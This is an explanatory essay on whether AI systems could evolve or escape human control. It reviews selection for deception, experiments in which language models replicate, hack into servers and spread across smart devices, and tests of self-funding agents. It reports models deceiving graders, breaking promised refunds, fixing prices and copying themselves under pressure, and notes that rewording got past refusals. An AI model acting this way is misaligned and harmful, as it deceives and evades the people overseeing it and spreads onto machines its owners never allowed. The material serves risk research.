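Selection would favour systems that are both capable and deceptive. People would get real improvements, which would make it harder to notice that anything was wrong.

Boudry answers that deception doesn't benefit AI systems, because companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people. Whether he is right depends on how often companies catch them. Suppose a system gains 3 points when it deceives the judges undetected and loses 10 when they detect it. If they detect deception half the time, a deceptive system loses 3.5 points on average. If they detect it only a tenth of the time, it gains 1.7. So Boudry is right as long as developers detect deception often enough, and they have to keep doing so as the systems become more capable.

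Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computing tasks instead of relying on human judgment. This would help with work that a computer can check, but it is hard to see how it would work for honesty or concern for people, the traits that matter most here. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and doesn't let them adjust their designs in response to what people do, so it shows only that breeding can select for deception.

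Another problem is that breeders see behaviour but not its causes. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) says this limits how well people can test for rare but catastrophic failures. A run of 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. If a million copies then each did one task a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day.

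Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers have always bred animals this way, and until recently they knew nothing about genes. That is true, but a vicious dog can hurt only a few people, and nobody makes a million copies of it.

Boudry's more fundamental objection is that current models don't really deceive. In biology, a deceiver gains something from deceiving, even if it is only a moth whose wing pattern helps it survive. Boudry says a language model has no such stake and produces deceptive text because people wrote plenty of it. This explanation fits some of the experiments in which models act like the villain of a story. It fits less well with the tests of OpenAI's o3, where reinforcement learning greatly strengthened the model's tendency to do whatever it thought its grader wanted. In one sense, a model also does have a stake. If developers build their next model from the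 one that looked best in tests, looking good affects which models have descendants, whether or not the model understands this.

### What happened when language models reproduced

Nearly all of this argument rests on analogies and models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested whether language models can reproduce and evolve. Hintze began with a model of about 1.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

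The model's "genome" was a 1,791-character text. As in von Neumann's design, the text had two uses. A computer ran it as a program to build and train a new model, and the new model learned to recite it. Hintze then prompted the new model with "Let there be life!" and used whatever it recited as the next genome. The model sometimes made mistakes when reciting, and these were the mutations.

Hintze followed one lineage of programs for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. The three sets of 20 contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. Every mutation in the other offspring was fatal, because almost any random change breaks a computer program. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless mutation changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

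Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genome while working as Hintze's coding assistant. To see whether other models could do it, Hintze gave nine flagship models a description of the task and up to five attempts each. Five of them wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally in compressed form succeeded. The provider's filter blocked the direct request to Opus 5.5.

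Hintze then tested whether selection could improve a replicator, starting with a deliberately poor one that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. In a population of 100 with a fixed amount of computing power, the average rate of exact copying rose to 92% in 16 generations, mostly because of two mutations. But selection can also destroy a population. When Hintze selected the parents in another population for using the least computing power to reproduce, a mutant that barely trained its offspring soon took over. The offspring couldn't reproduce, and the whole population died out in the next generation.

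Hintze also tested what happens to abilities that selection doesn't reward. One lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but was selected only for copying itself efficiently and accurately. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them. Hintze selected another lineage for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It went from roughly random play to a perfect score in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

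The loss of facts is probably the most relevant result for the argument about selfish AI. If an AI's concern for people neither helped nor hindered its reproduction, it could gradually disappear by accident, as the facts did. In the example with the 1.8-fold and 2-fold growth rates, it would disappear faster because it slows reproduction. But these were very small models in a closed environment that ran their programs for them, and nobody has yet seen a large model lose its values this way.

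### Why exact copies matter

The simplest way for a large model to reproduce is to copy its file of weights. This takes few resources and produces an exact copy, so there is no new variation for selection to act on. Living things can't copy themselves exactly, because some errors always remain.

Hintze tried to get round the problem by having small models mutate their weights as they copied them. With 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, the average score on the block-catching task rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them. Twelve populations survived by switching mutation off. Each had evolved a "#" in the line of the program that made the mutations, so the computer skipped the rest of that line. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

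A model could also pass on what it has learned by training a new model. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The new model, or child, learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly. But after two days of training on a rented processor, which cost $100 to $200, its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Training a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

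The cost might not stop a rich AI, since 100 such cards could finish the training in about 16 days. But the smallest model that wrote a replicator is 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B, and larger models are more expensive to train. More money may not solve the other problem, because models that learn from other models tend to lose whatever is rare in their training data, and Hintze expects each generation to lose more.

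These results support Boudry on one important point. An escaped frontier model that copied its weights would not gradually turn selfish, because its thousandth copy would be the same as its first. The copies would be as honest and helpful, or as misaligned, as the original, and any misalignment would come from its training rather than from natural selection.

Exact copying doesn't stop selection between models that already differ, however. The helpful and selfish lineages at the start of this section both copied themselves perfectly, and the selfish one still took over. Harris sets out the general rule, which the biologist Ronald Fisher proved for living things. Without mutation, the average growth rate of a population rises in each generation by

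Var(f) / f̄,

where f is the growth rate of each lineage, f̄ is the average, and Var(f) measures how much the lineages differ. In the example this is about 0.0002 at the start and 0.005 when the two are equally common, and it falls back towards zero as the helpful systems become rare. If several companies' models escaped and copied themselves exactly, selection could still favour the most selfish of them, but it couldn't produce anything more selfish than that.

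An agent can also change without any change to its weights. Two agents can run the same model with different instructions, memories and tools, and pass these on to their copies. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to examine the whole agent, including whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts and memories persist in them, whether anything varies, what makes some variants succeed, and what the agent can reach outside its own computer. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. If such an agent could also copy itself, it would copy its abilities easily and exactly while varying how it used them, a combination that Hintze didn't test.

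Hintze also leaves open the possibility that a model could copy its weights and then train the copy a little on material that it inherits and changes. This would take far fewer resources than teaching a child from nothing. Researchers have built parts of such a system, but to Hintze's knowledge nobody has put them together.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the small models the stronger evidence. Hintze thinks it is already feasible to evolve a small replicator that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks. Such a program would be far from general intelligence, but it could do harm without it, as the rabies virus does. It would also know very little and depend entirely on other people's computers, so it would be more like an improved computer virus than a civilisation of machines.

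### What feral AI would be like

Boudry expects an arms race if AI goes feral, but not human extinction. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and defenders have kept adapting. Parasites and predators rarely drive their hosts or prey to extinction. People could also use domesticated AI to hunt feral AI. Boudry thinks a rogue AI could cause extinction only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

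A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs are not wolves. Because their ancestors lived with people, they are still more likely to lick someone than bite them. Feral AI might likewise keep the helpful habits that its developers gave it. It probably would if it copied itself exactly. But if copies varied and the helpful ones reproduced more slowly, less helpful variants would eventually replace them. That could happen quickly, since AI generations could be much shorter than a dog's.

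The comparison with computer viruses also has a weakness. Most viruses still don't mutate, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, but a feral AI that could program could write its own next version. Müller and colleagues say in their reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other machines to do it. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but think the behaviour could let evolution begin.

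Parasites usually spare their hosts as a species because a parasite with no hosts left dies out too. Boudry knows of one major exception, the mammoths and other big animals that people hunted to extinction. He replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have the help of domesticated AI. But people were also not parasites on mammoths, since they could eat other things. An AI lineage that depends on human engineers and power stations would die out if it destroyed them, although natural selection doesn't plan ahead and can favour a lineage that destroys what it depends on. A self-sufficient AI population could survive without people, as the hunters could without mammoths.

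## The case that no self-sufficient machine population can be safe

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, of the research programme AI Safety Camp, think that any self-sufficient AI population would eventually kill everyone, even if it had good goals and never tried to take over. They call their theory substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the material something runs on, such as silicon and metal for a computer or living cells for a person. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction to the theory, calls a safe version impossible in principle and concludes that people shouldn't build such systems.

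Landry and Ellen use "AGI" to mean machinery that maintains and adapts itself without people, so their argument doesn't cover a very capable AI that still depends on human engineers. *Limits to Control* also sets a low bar for safety, since it counts AI as safe if its operations leave surroundings in which humans can survive.

### From rust to extinction

In outline, the argument is:

1. Machines wear out, so a self-sufficient population has to keep making new parts. It also keeps learning. Both processes bring changes that nobody can fully predict.
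2. Some changes affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common.
3. Machines need different conditions from living things, so many effects that help machines harm life.
4. No control system can detect and correct enough of these effects.
5. The harm therefore builds up until people can't live on Earth.

For example, people need oxygen and water, but both corrode metal. In one hypothetical case, an AI population cares about people and has strict rules against poisoning them. One of its factories develops a coating that makes motors last 20 years instead of 15. That factory needs fewer replacements, so it can build more machines, and it passes the recipe on to each new factory. The coating also sheds traces of a compound that slowly kills soil fungi, an effect nobody thought to test for. The AI eventually notices and bans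 the coating, but by then thousands of factories use it. They also use many other coatings, coolants and lubricants whose effects are harder to trace, and after a few centuries of this, crops no longer grow.

The coating spreads because it keeps machines running, whatever they are trying to do, and none of them wants to harm anyone or gain power. This is the main difference from the argument about power-seeking, in which an AI gathers resources because they help with its goals. Ellen compares the coating's spread to the evolution of feathers, which began as hair-like growths on small dinosaurs that were not trying to fly. Giving an AI good goals would answer the argument about power-seeking, but on this theory it would only delay the end.

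### How different the needs are

*The convergent dynamic we missed*, a short statement of the theory, uses temperature as its example. Making chips means melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, computers run best when very cold, and human bodies always need something close to room temperature. Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety*, adds that silicon chemistry mostly happens between 500 and 3,000 °C, while carbon chemistry, on which life depends, mostly happens between about −100 and 500 °C.

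But a machine can need extreme conditions on the inside without needing them everywhere. People already melt silicon in furnaces without making the surroundings uninhabitable. The conflict becomes serious only at a very large scale. For example, if an economy 1,000 times the size of today's ran on nuclear reactors and used 1,000 times as much energy, its waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 10 °C.

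Ellen grants that an AI could measure and control temperature, but argues that its control systems would miss countless subtler conditions. Once someone can name a harmful condition, an AI can monitor it, so the argument has to depend on harms that nobody has named. This makes the theory hard to test.

The machines' needs would also overlap more with people's if the machines were made differently. When asked about bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI, Ellen replied that the theory would apply to them only to a limited extent, if at all. According to Yen's summary, carbon-based chips would reduce the danger from toxic materials but would still compete with people for resources.

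In the debate on the forum LessWrong under Ellen's main statement of the theory, *The Control Problem Unsolved or Unsolvable*, a reader called Mitchell pointed out that machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island, and that even if most machines left, those that stayed would multiply. Mitchell then raised the survival of cows in India, where most Hindus have refused to eat them for thousands of years. Ellen replied that cows and people need much the same surroundings, and that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal.

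This answer is reasonable if the machines are a loose population that nobody runs. It is much weaker if the machines, unlike cane toads, can make a rule and enforce it on one another.

### Exact copying and a single system

Computers can copy information almost perfectly, so selection has little variation to act on. A reader of *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI could keep many copies of itself, have them check one another, and switch off any that had changed. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and the copies fail independently. A majority vote of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote of seven about once in three million. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has worked with Landry and Ellen on the theory, similarly said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that once AI systems are reliable enough, combining them could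 make the whole far more reliable than any one of them.

Ellen replies that this works for stored data because it's clear what counts as an error, such as a 1 that should be a 0. It's much less clear in a neural network, let alone in an automated economy. A self-sufficient AI also has to keep learning, so its code can't stay the same.

Voting could probably stop random damage from changing an AI's values, which is one of the ways the theory says things could go wrong. But it wouldn't help with the coating. Every copy of the recipe could be exact, and every copy of the AI could agree that the recipe was good, because none of them knew about the fungi.

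Another objection is that natural selection needs competitors, and a single AI that ran everything would have none. Ellen answers that such an AI would still consist of many parts, and some could spread at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do. Intelligence is not a complete defence either. Rats are far more capable than the single-celled parasite toxoplasma, yet it makes them lose their fear of the smell of cats, which then eat them and spread the parasite.

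Bodies are often good at suppressing cancer, however. Elephants have many times more cells than people but rarely die of cancer. Ellen would say that evolution protects elephants because cancer kills them, whereas a part that harms people doesn't harm the machines. In *The Control Problem Unsolved or Unsolvable*, Ellen even describes people as the parasites, because any safeguard that protects them slows the machines' growth. Ellen expects selection to remove such safeguards.

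That would be a serious problem if several machine populations were competing, because the one without safeguards would grow fastest. It matters much less in a single system. A conveyor belt can't multiply unless the factory's owner orders more, and an owner with no rivals can accept a slightly slower factory. The remaining danger is that the owner orders something harmful by mistake.

### How much control is enough

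The argument therefore depends mainly on step 4, the claim about control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, makes the very strong claim that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system could have. Ellen and several readers agreed that this claim is the crux.

Ellen argues that control has five stages: an AI has to sense the world, model it, simulate what might happen, compare the result with its values, and act. It misses something at every stage, and the gaps compound. If each stage dealt with 90% of the relevant effects, only 59% would get through all five. Natural selection has no such gaps, because it acts through every physical effect that helps a part survive, whether or not anyone has measured it.

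According to the summary, small errors can also grow. The behaviour of a gas is easy to predict because the motions of its molecules average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in their starting positions can eventually ruin the forecast. An AI's effects on the world might be hard to predict for the same reason.

These arguments make a good case that control would be incomplete, but they don't show that it would fail. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual molecules, and space agencies steer probes past several moons by correcting their course along the way.

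Selection doesn't change this, because the harmful coating, like the selfish AI lineages, would become less common if inspectors removed it faster than it spread. If factories that used it multiplied 5% faster each year than the others, replacing it in 6% of them each year would be enough to reduce its share, even though the inspectors missed the other 94%. Comparing the number of effects an AI can track with the number that exist therefore doesn't settle whether control would fail.

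Mitchell argued more generally that it is easy to describe toy worlds in which control succeeds, so its failure would have to follow from facts about our world, not from logic alone. Ellen replied that a system controls a smaller portion of its own effects as it becomes more complex. That may be true, but the portion could shrink a great deal and still include the effects that would kill people.

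A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argued that engineers already keep failures rare in very complicated systems by adding backups and not pushing the systems to their limits, and that a more intelligent AI should do better. Landry countered with the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier crashes had given them strong reason to be careful. The incident is a good example of a control failure, but people corrected it before it grew. The plane landed safely, nobody died, and inspectors checked the other aircraft of that type.

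People have corrected harmful effects on a planetary scale too. Refrigerators once used chemicals that seemed very safe, but in the 1970s scientists found that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and governments phased them out. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* anticipates such examples, arguing that people have some hope of not wrecking the environment because they would die with it, while an AI would have no such built-in reason to stop.

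This reply changes the subject from what an AI can do to what it wants. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to stop, since continuing would kill them. If the theory works only for an AI that doesn't care, it is the ordinary alignment problem again. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, made this criticism of Yen's summary. Landry answered that alignment depends on a shared metabolism, because two kinds of being that draw energy in different ways will come to value increasingly different things. He offers no evidence for this, and there are counterexamples. For instance, museums keep paintings, which have no metabolism, at a steady humidity for generations.

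Any harm that was going to kill everyone would eventually have visible effects, such as illness or failed harvests. An AI that had missed the cause could work backwards from these effects to find it. The theory therefore holds only if some harms are already beyond repair when they become visible. There could be such harms, for example a poison that builds up for a century and then lasts for a thousand years. But Landry and Ellen would have to show that every self-sufficient population must eventually produce one and fail to stop it.

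If an AI concluded that it couldn't stay safe, it might shut itself down. Supporters of the theory reply that this could work in a laboratory but might come too late for an AI already running much of the world. The parts that were hardest to switch off would then be the most likely to survive the shutdown.

### How long it would take

Ellen's main statement of the theory defines the long term as infinite in theory and "decades to centuries" in practice. Landry estimates that selection among machine parts would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem. Ellen gives several reasons for this speed. Machines could reuse existing software instead of evolving it from nothing, standard hardware lets code spread fast, and factories can make new parts in days or months. The Earth is also much further from what machines need than from what people need, so machines would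 change it more. These points give reason to expect selection to work faster on machines than it did on early life, which took billions of years to produce us, but they don't show that extinction would take 500 years rather than 50,000.

In Yen's summary, people could survive only behind a barrier separating their surroundings from the machines'. The machines would have to maintain it perfectly for ever, because a single pinhole could let in something that multiplied until no life was left. Whether the barrier must last for a long time or for ever matters a lot. Suppose the chance of a fatal breach is 1 in 100,000 each year. The table gives the chance that people survive if this risk stays constant and if it halves every century as the machines get better at maintenance.

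| Period | Risk stays the same | Risk halves every century |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 years | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1 million years | 0.005% | 99.8% |

A constant risk, however small, makes a breach certain eventually, but with a falling risk people have a 99.8% chance of surviving forever. So "it could fail at any time" doesn't imply "it will fail". Landry and Ellen's argument depends on the risk staying up, which they expect because the machines keep changing and creating new ways to fail. That is plausible for a population that never stops growing, but less so for one that stabilizes.

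### What has been proved

Nobody has published a proof of the theory. When a reader asked for the proof of the claim about control, Ellen asked for patience and compared the proof to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which relied on methods new to mathematicians. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Ellen's call for help writing a proof, acknowledges that no mathematical theorem yet derives the claim from sound premises. Landry had set out the reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers couldn't easily check.

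Over five conversations with Sandberg, Landry reduced the argument to a simpler model that represents the AI as a function turning strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. "Hashiness" measures how thoroughly the function scrambles its input. If changing one digit of the input can change the whole output, a controller will struggle to keep the output within safe limits. The aim was to prove that, beyond some level of complexity, no controller could guarantee it. In June 2025, Landry, Sandberg and others met in Louisville, Kentucky, to discuss such limits. On the reading list for HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, the formal paper by Sandberg and two colleagues was still marked as forthcoming.

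Even a successful proof of this kind would show only that nobody can guarantee an AI's behaviour, which is also true of people. It would not show that imperfect control leads to the death of all organic life, a step that Ellen's project left as "next work".

Related theorems have the same gap. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AGI infallibly, in every case and in a reasonable time. Yen's summary relies on an older result, Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that could tell whether any given program has a particular property, such as being safe. But developers don't need a test that works on every possible program, because they can choose a design that is easy to check, as bridge engineers do. Yen replies that nobody could restrict a self-modifying AI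 to programs that are easy to check, which is again the claim about control. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes a theorem by David Wolpert that "no device can control itself". Wolpert uses a strict mathematical definition of control, and many devices regulate themselves well enough in the ordinary sense.

Some steps of the theory are therefore much better supported than others. It is well established that machines wear out, that changes have unforeseen effects, and that selection favours whatever lasts and multiplies. Machines and living things need different conditions, but it is less clear that they need different planets. Landry and Ellen have argued for the claim about control, mostly by analogy, but haven't proved it. They have largely asserted, rather than argued, that a failure of control must end in extinction.

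Ellen told Mitchell that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI. That position is easier to defend because it requires only a substantial chance that control would fail. The usual discussion of alignment is mostly about whether the first powerful systems will have good goals, but a self-sufficient population would also have to stay safe through every later generation of parts, software and factories. After the first few generations, the machines would be doing most of the checking.

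## How close AI systems are to copying and paying for themselves

No self-sufficient AI population exists to test, but researchers can test self-copying and self-funding, two simpler abilities that come well before self-sufficiency. Tests of copying have progressed quickly since 2025. There is much less evidence on earning, and most of it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to launch a self-funding agent.

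### Testing the steps separately

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides copying into parts. Black, Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the model elsewhere, and keeping it there for a long time.

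The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The measure, pass@10, counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. This is fairly generous, since a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An agent might well get ten attempts at installing software, but a bank is unlikely to let it try again after spotting a fake passport.

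The models could rent servers, write self-spreading programs, and move model weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks as legitimate customers and to build set-ups that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

The AI Security Institute also cautioned that success on every part wouldn't guarantee success on the whole. For instance, an agent that gets each of eight steps right 80% of the time completes all eight only 17% of the time.

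### Copying from machine to machine

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether an AI agent could break into another computer, copy over a model's weights and the software that lets the model act as an agent, and start the copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the agent received one written instruction and the address of the other computer, which ran a website with a security flaw. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. In an earlier test by other researchers, a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts, but those researchers had given it access to the second machine.

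The table gives the main results. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Agent | Model it copied | Working copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
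| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The best-known result is the rise from 6% to 81% in under a year, but Claude was installing Qwen rather than copying itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own systems. Any further copies would therefore be made by Qwen, which succeeded 19% of the time. The Qwen agents did copy themselves, so their lower figures matter more for self-copying AI.

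The rise also had little to do with hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8 and got a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and moved the weights in all 35. It was better at transferring large files, installing software and fixing whatever went wrong, which is routine system administration. The break-in was so easy that these results show little about progress in hacking.

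These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 15%. Qwen3.5-122B's was 7%. Refusals would matter a good deal if an AI decided to copy itself, but less if a criminal gave the orders, because rewording the request often got around them and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

The copies could also copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, its copies in 9% against a second, and their copies in 6% against a third. In a separate demonstration, the team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave the smaller Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It reached the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help, moving its own weights each time, and the team then stopped it.

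A 6% success rate could sustain a lineage, because a copy can try more than once. At that rate, it needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one new copy. A successful attempt took 30 to 60 minutes. If failures take about as long and there are enough easy targets, a copy could replace itself within a day.

Palisade showed real self-copying, but among machines it had chosen and prepared. Each target had one simple flaw, no alarms or other defences, and login details within the intruder's reach. Each also had an expensive chip with enough memory to run the model, and Qwen3.5-122B's weights alone take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this.

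An AI that can copy itself may not try to do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the AI Security Institute's finding that success on its copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment in which over half the models tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under pressure and gave them access to a group of servers. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using self-copying agents than about an AI escaping control on its own. That seems right for now, since models mostly don't try to copy themselves unprompted, but a criminal could instruct them to.

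Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their own rules on AI systems that can copy themselves. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

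### Household devices

Few internet-connected computers have the chips that Palisade's agents needed. Internet-connected televisions and ovens are far more common and often badly protected. On 12 October 2026, two Anthropic researchers suggested that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They based this on several experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

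One experiment tested whether a small model could get an AI running on unfamiliar hardware. Ordinary malware often fails on a machine its author didn't plan for, while a model can read the error messages and try something else. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the research, the small model was Qwen3.5-9B, and it installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model from Meta.

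The same account describes a follow-up in which each new agent inherited its predecessors' notes on what had gone wrong. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later ones between 61% and 84%, with no change to the weights. Such inheritance could let copies evolve. Access to an expert adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, because the small model didn't produce useful questions.

In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If an agent had to write, say, 100,000 tokens to make one copy, it would need about three days. The researchers had also divided up and installed the model themselves.

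One experiment used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices on a closed network. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, directed the spread from device to device. The spread reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the full cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

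Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate.

### What the critics got right

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the Anthropic experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. Wright (2026) reported in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’* that Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, called the work "fear mongering driven marketing".

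Kurtzer has a good case on the first two points. GLM-5.2 is far too big for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout, and Llama 3.1 8B was the model that spread. Switching off that server would have stopped the whole process. The devices also accepted connections without a login, so there was very little to hack. In a harder test with two networks joined by a gateway, the researchers handled the security barriers and the installation for the models. Zhou and Freeman disclosed these limits and described the eight-machine result as an upper bound on real-world success, but someone who read only the headline could easily have missed that.

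The complaint about agency is weaker, since in the eight-machine test the AI found the next device, installed the model and checked that it worked without anyone guiding it. Palisade had already answered the other two complaints in May. Its Qwen agents broke into machines, though badly defended ones, and copied their own weights. They needed expensive chips, however, while Anthropic's agents spread across something like cheap devices without copying the model that directed them.

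For the forecast to come true, both gaps would have to close at once. A small model would have to match GLM-5.2's skill while running on the infected devices, at roughly the speed of the television boxes.

Even at a slow rate of one doubling every three days, one copy would become a million in about 60 days if nobody removed any. There are enough devices for widespread copying. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that ordinary malware called Kimwolf once infected more than two million, mostly cheap television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, two million would have room for about 133,000 copies. But all two million together would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny for an AI company.

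### An agent with a wallet

An agent that doesn't steal its computing has to earn the money to pay for it, and Sigil Wen's Automaton is the best-known attempt to build one that does this legally. According to Conway Research's description of the software, the agent is meant to start by creating its own cryptocurrency wallet. Its creator puts in some money and writes a first instruction, such as to sell a particular service. The agent then repeatedly checks its balance, decides what to do, does it, and looks at the result. It pays for servers and a language model in digital dollars, so it doesn't need a bank account and avoids the kind of identity check that the models in RepliBench struggled with.

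When money runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks. If its balance keeps falling, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. If it has money to spare, it can rent another server, fund a second wallet and write the first instruction for a "child", which then has to earn the money it runs on. The child receives a program and some money but no model weights. When both parent and child rent models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, those companies could cut them off, which was part of Buterin's complaint about the project.

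The Automaton combines self-funding with a limited form of self-copying, at least in principle. There don't seem to be any public accounts showing how much Automatons have earned from customers and how much they have spent. Money from a creator or an admirer wouldn't show that an Automaton can support itself.

According to the title of its blog post, the samiopenlife agent spent about $30 a day and earned 63 cents (if both figures are in dollars), so it covered only about 2% of its costs.

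### AI in charge of a shop

Researchers have also tested whether AI can run a business. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and has to stock a vending machine and set its prices over several months or a year. In the original version, from early 2025, the best model made more money on average than a human player, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude treated its business as closed and tried to report the machine's continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

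Results improved quickly. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average in a later version covering a simulated year. It also used some methods that would get a human shopkeeper into trouble, such as telling a customer a refund was coming and then deciding not to send it, and arranging prices with competitors.

Real customers were harder to handle than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic's Project Vend had Claude run a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let staff talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. In a second phase later that year, with newer models, better record-keeping and stricter procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money. But journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar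 machine to give away its stock, including a games console.

Even a profitable shop in these tests is some way from funding itself, because people restocked the shelves and the profit didn't have to cover the cost of running Claude. The simulation is also fairly forgiving, since it leaves out difficulties such as reporters trying to get a free PlayStation. The tests do show that running a simple business is within reach of current models, provided that somebody else looks after the premises and pays to run the model.

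### A monthly budget

Renting an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, to run Qwen3.6-27B would cost an agent $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. At $1.50, a 30-day month costs $1,080. If storage, outside tools and transaction fees add $120, a figure invented for this example, the agent needs $1,200 a month to keep running. A larger model on two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair, would need $3,600 to $5,760 a month for the chips alone. The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues cite took in about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make about $870 a month, which wouldn't cover even the cheaper option.

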